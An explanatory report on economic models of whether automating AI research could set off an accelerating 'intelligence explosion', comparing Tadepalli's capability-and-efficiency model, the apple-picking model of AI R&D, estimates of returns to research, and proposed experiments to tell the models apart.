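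Eth and Davidson collected Epoch AI's estimates of *r* for several fields. The central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These estimates leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Eth and Davidson think each of these could plausibly double *r*, so their best guess is about 1 to 4. The two adjustments are rough guesses, but they account for much of the gap between this range and the threshold.

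Later estimates are also mostly above 1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden put *r* at 1.2 for computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, according to a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Ho and Whitfill got 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21).

The figure of 1.89 depends on counting published papers about language processing as research effort. This leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature of language models that came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3x a year and spending on compute about 3.7x. If compute has a weight of two thirds, research effort grew about 3.2x a year while efficiency grew about 3x. This gives an *r* of 0.96, which is about half the other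 estimate and below the threshold.

This second measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true *r* could be higher. Ho and Whitfill also warn that the underlying equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. With enough AI researchers, the equation gives unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run.

### Separating capability from efficiency

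A model that represents research effort as a single number implies that enough weak researchers can match one brilliant researcher. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, notes that in such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli finds this implausible. His October 2026 paper replaces the single number with two, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that agents can do. Efficiency is how much research work agents do on those tasks per unit of compute. Doing the same task better counts as a gain in efficiency, because the model treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task, though not across research as a whole.

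The level of AI technology, *A*, improves at the rate

**dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)**

Here *R* is research output and δ is a constant. As before, *λ* allows for duplicated work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better technology then improves both capability and efficiency:

**share of tasks that only people can do = A^(−μ)**

**efficiency = c × A^η**

The constants *μ* and *η* set how strongly each one responds. Efficiency multiplied by the stock of agent compute gives *X*, the agents' total labor, in units of one researcher's work. The stock of agent compute and the number of human researchers, *L*, both stay fixed. If *α* is the share of tasks that agents can do, and the company divides its labor in the best way, research output is

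**R = (α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))**

In this formula, *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, a different quantity from the elasticity between labor and experiments. Tadepalli assumes it is below 1, so writing a lot of code cannot fully make up for a lack of good hypotheses. The formula applies until agents can do so many tasks that people are better off helping with some of those too. After that, output is *L* + *X*.

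An invented company with 1,000 human researchers and a *σ* of 0.5 shows how the two quantities interact. The entries are research output, measured in researchers:

| Agents' total labor | Agents can do 50% of tasks | Agents can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 researchers' worth | 3,600 | 11,000 |
| 1 million researchers' worth | 4,000 | 926,000 |

Multiplying the agents' labor by 100 adds about 10% to output when people still have to do half of the tasks. Raising the share of tasks that agents can do to 99%, without adding agent labor, triples output. Doing both raises output about 250-fold.

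### Why an explosion needs both

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit output, as in Amdahl's law. However efficient the agents become, output can't exceed *L* ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), which is 4,000 when agents can do half of the tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less agent labor. Output then can't exceed *L* + *X*, which is 11,000 in the top row. Tadepalli compares efficiency to population growth because it adds to the number of agents, while capability only widens the range of jobs they can do.

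For an explosion, both ceilings have to rise fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

**efficiency returns = λη ÷ β > 1**

**capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β) > 1**

Efficiency returns are the same *r* as before, applied to the cost of running models. They are the number of times agent labor doubles when cumulative research doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in research. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates and by how much.

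Agents never take over all research in this model, because the human share, *A*^(−μ), never reaches zero. An explosion is still possible if that share keeps shrinking fast enough. The conditions for an explosion depend on rates of change that researchers can already estimate, so they are easier to check before full automation.

### From prices and time horizons to returns

Nobody can observe *A* directly, so Tadepalli rewrites the conditions in terms of growth rates:

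**efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research labor**

**capability returns = k × s × growth of time horizons ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research labor)**

The growth rates are logarithmic, so a threefold yearly increase counts as ln(3), or 1.1. These are the inputs:

| Input | Main value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 (2.5x a year) | 1.5x to 7.5x |
| Growth of research labor | 0.86 (2.4x a year) | 1.9x to 3.2x |
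| Growth of time horizons | 1.93 (6.9x a year) | 4.8x to 10.6x |
| Software's share of horizon growth (*s*) | 46% | 31% to 71% |
| How quickly long tasks become rare (*k*) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Elasticity between tasks (*σ*) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

Efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, based on the prices of open-weight models, has half the weight and is 1.17 on this scale. The other three have a sixth each and are based on the computation needed to train models. One is 0.99, for language models, and another is 0.92, for image recognition. The last is 0.09 because it counts only improvements that help small models as much as large ones, which came to about 2.6x over 11 years.

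Leaving out the low estimate, with the other relative weights unchanged, gives efficiency growth of about 1.08 and raises efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.26. The price data alone give 1.36. But there is a case for including the low estimate, because a company with a fixed stock of chips could not count on improvements that appear only in ever larger training runs.

For capability, Tadepalli has to turn time horizons into a share of research work:

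1. He assumes that a model can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it.
2. He uses 96 of METR's tasks with measured human times to estimate how much work is in tasks of each length. Above four hours, the share of work in tasks longer than *T* is roughly proportional to T^(−k).
3. With a *k* of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon removes 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work that only people could do.
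4. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. If software accounts for 46% of that growth, software alone would double them about every nine and a half months.

The second step uses little data on long tasks, since only 15 of the 96 took people more than four hours and the longest took 18.5 hours. If the curve starts at one hour instead, *k* falls to 0.52, and each doubling of the horizon removes only 30% of the remaining human work. The first step is also doubtful, because METR's repeated runs show that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for agents. METR also chose tasks that a program can score, while the last research tasks left to people may be the ones with no clear score.

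Nobody has measured *σ*, so Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's economic model of automation. The value affects only capability returns, which have a larger margin for error.

### An explosion in about half of the draws

With the main values, efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are 3.45. Both are above 1, so the model produces an explosion, but a fall of about 6% in efficiency returns would prevent it.

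Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates. The 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Both were above 1 in 49% of the draws, only capability returns in 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%.

Of the model's six inputs, the rate of efficiency progress matters most to whether an explosion occurs. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome, while learning the other five together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws, so in this model the most likely obstacle to an explosion is that agents of a given ability do not get cheaper to run quickly enough.

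Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It results from drawing from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and comes from before agents did much research. A different but reasonable choice of sources would change the result considerably, as the estimate of 0.09 shows.

He also warns that the model leaves out experiment compute. The omission could reverse the result. If experiments had the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill estimate, and an elasticity of substitution of 1 with labor, efficiency returns of 1.07 would be equivalent to only about 0.36. An explosion would then require returns above 3, which is outside Tadepalli's 95% interval. The reduction would be smaller if better software also let the same chips run more useful experiments.

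Another simplification probably makes an explosion look easier than it would be. In the model, agents are equally efficient at every task they can do, but real agents usually need more computation for tasks they have only just learned. The models that set record scores have become more expensive to run, even as the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen. If each newly automated task is expensive at first, the agents' total labor grows more slowly than the falling price of a fixed ability suggests.

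Capability counts only tasks that people can already do, so an agent much better than any person at choosing research directions would count merely as more efficient at that task. A model that gave more weight to such judgment could produce a faster takeoff.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues test for self-sustaining acceleration more directly, by estimating how much more productive AI research becomes when a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by one point. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if each point raises research productivity by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents launched.

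The threshold comes from multiplying three effects:

**returns to research × research productivity gained per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1**

This calculation assumes that the returns to research are about 1, since efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Judging by past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. At a 9% gain in research productivity per point, that makes research about 1.5 times as productive. This supports another 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but keeping up the pace would take another doubling.

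Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation, and they think the effect per point has been growing. People also tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, so the true figure may have started lower than 9%. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who both worked on the paper, write in a note for METR (2026) that the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. They do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

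An acceleration may also be real but temporary. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each take half of the computation, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that step 100 times as efficient makes the whole process only 1.98 times as efficient. Some improvements also have low limits. Code that already gets half of a chip's possible speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", which ends unless agents learn to improve the other step.

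### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, start from the observation that agents often find easy improvements and then stop. They compare research to picking apples. People can eventually reach any apple on the tree. An agent picks faster and more cheaply, but can reach only the low ones. If a company spends *x* on people and *y* on agents, the share of improvements still to find is

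**share left = q × e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − q) × e^(−hx)**

Here *q* is the share of improvements that agents can find, and *h* and *a* are the rates of finding improvements per dollar spent on people and on agents, respectively. People and agents can both find the improvements in the first term, but only people can find those in the second. More spending on agents shrinks the first term toward zero and leaves the second unchanged.

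The cheapest plan is to spend on agents first, until another dollar would achieve as much if it went to people. With a large enough budget, that happens when

**spending on agents = (1/a) × ln(q(a − h) ÷ ((1 − q)h))**

After that, every further dollar should go to people. Suppose that $1 million of human work finds about a tenth of whatever improvements are left. The table shows how the best plan changes when agents get cheaper or better:

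| | Share within agents' reach | Agents' speed per dollar, compared with people | Best spending on agents | Share of all improvements agents find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agents | 40% | 10x | $1.8 million | 33% |
| Same agents, ten times cheaper | 40% | 100x | $0.4 million | 39% |
| Better agents, same cost | 60% | 10x | $2.6 million | 56% |

When the cost of agents falls tenfold, the company spends about three quarters less on them, and they find only slightly more improvements. The company spends more on agents if their reach is longer, and they find far more. Doubling the first agents' budget would be a poor use of money, because they would find about 6% of all improvements with the second $1.8 million, while people would find 11% with the same amount.

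Progress jumps when a new model comes out. Agents quickly make the improvements the model is capable of, and people then continue from there, with the same percentage return on their work as before. The gains last, but progress speeds up only temporarily. Agents also score lower on measures of ability when they start from work that other agents have already improved.

### Shallow and deep improvements

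The evidence that Cunningham and Shetty collected in early 2026 is consistent with this. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, let an agent work on a small language model for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but most were adjustments to settings, and he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

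The NanoGPT speedrun shows a similar difference. Human contributors introduced Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters during training, which cut training time by 21%. Developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two records set with help from AI cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%, by using faster library functions and combining two operations on the chip.

Small improvements can still be valuable at a large company. Google's AlphaEvolve agent made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power through better scheduling. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do best on tasks where tests are quick and cheap, such as improving prompts or the software around a model. They expect less from agents on pretraining, where finding out whether an idea works at full scale is expensive.

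### When agent labor is abundant

Cunningham and Shetty also sketch a version in which agents improve AI itself. Each generation of agents makes every improvement within its reach, and the total improvement determines how far the next generation can reach. Progress sustains itself only if there are enough improvements just beyond the current limit. Suppose one generation's reach grows by 10 percentage points. If the newly reachable improvements extend the next generation's reach by 12 points, growth accelerates. If they extend it by only 8, and each later gain is again 80% of the one before, the total gain never exceeds 50 points.

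This version leaves out the cost of agent labor. It assumes that companies will keep paying for agents until the agents find little more, so the limit is always how far the agents can reach. The model is presented as a proof of concept, and it is not calibrated to show which of the two cases applies.

Tadepalli objects that treating AI labor as abundant leaves out efficiency, which his own results suggest is the more likely obstacle. Whether the assumption is reasonable probably depends on the type of research. A company can easily afford to have agents try every way to speed up a short program, but not every change to a frontier training run.

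Tadepalli's model has the opposite weakness. Because *A* is a single number, the model represents software with many easy improvements left the same way as equally good software whose easy improvements agents have already made. In the apple-picking model, that difference determines whether further agent work is worth paying for.

### Different predictions about spending and pace

The two models differ most clearly when agents become cheaper but not more capable. In Tadepalli's model, cheaper agents mean more agent labor. If agents can already do nearly all tasks, output rises almost in proportion to that labor, so a company has good reason to keep buying agent compute between model releases. In the apple-picking model, the same agents soon run out of improvements to find, so the company doesn't need to spend as much on them.

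When people still do half of the tasks, though, cheaper agents achieve little in Tadepalli's model too. The two models also differ less once agents can reach every improvement that people can. The second term in the apple-picking formula then disappears, and the amount of agent labor matters again because agents no longer run out of improvements they can reach while others remain. The models therefore differ mainly over the period when agents can do most research but not all of it.

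The models also imply different patterns over time. With constant returns above 1, progress in Tadepalli's model eventually accelerates smoothly and lastingly. In the apple-picking model, progress speeds up after each release, then returns to the human pace. A company's overall record might look smooth in either case because, as Cunningham and Shetty point out, new models come out often, people's discoveries open up new work for agents, and AI also helps people directly. So METR's finding that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed is not evidence for one model over the other.

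### How to tell which model is right

A variant of the randomized test that Cunningham and colleagues recommend could distinguish the two theories. A company would keep its agents unchanged and give some teams several times as much agent compute, others more people, and others both. In Tadepalli's model, people and agents do complementary tasks, so teams that get both should gain more than the sum of the two separate gains. In the apple-picking model, people and agents partly compete for the same improvements, so teams that get both should gain no more than that sum. All teams would need enough experiment compute, because a shortage of experiments could hide the difference.

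Giving agents only more compute would be a weaker test. If they found few further improvements, the reason could be that few were within reach or that there were too few people to do the remaining tasks. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for data on the returns to spending on agents, people and mixed teams, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

A dated list of improvements would also help, showing whether a person or an agent found each one and which AI model the agent used. If the apple-picking model is right, agents' discoveries should cluster soon after each AI model's release and become rare before the next. A steady rate of discoveries from an unchanged AI model would count against the apple-picking model, unless people kept opening up new work for the agents.

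The evidence is mixed. METR's NanoGPT runs favor apple-picking, because the agents' progress slowed even though they had plenty of chips. OpenAI's spending record fits it less well, because use of agents rose steeply after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July and kept climbing into October instead of falling back. However, researchers were still learning how to use agents, and newer models had arrived by then, so rising use does not prove that each model kept finding improvements.

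Agents also seem able to do a wider range of research than when Cunningham and Shetty wrote. OpenAI's researchers credit Codex with helping to produce key insights about pretraining, where Cunningham and Shetty expected agents to struggle most. If agents start to make such discoveries regularly, the number of agents a company can afford to run will matter more.
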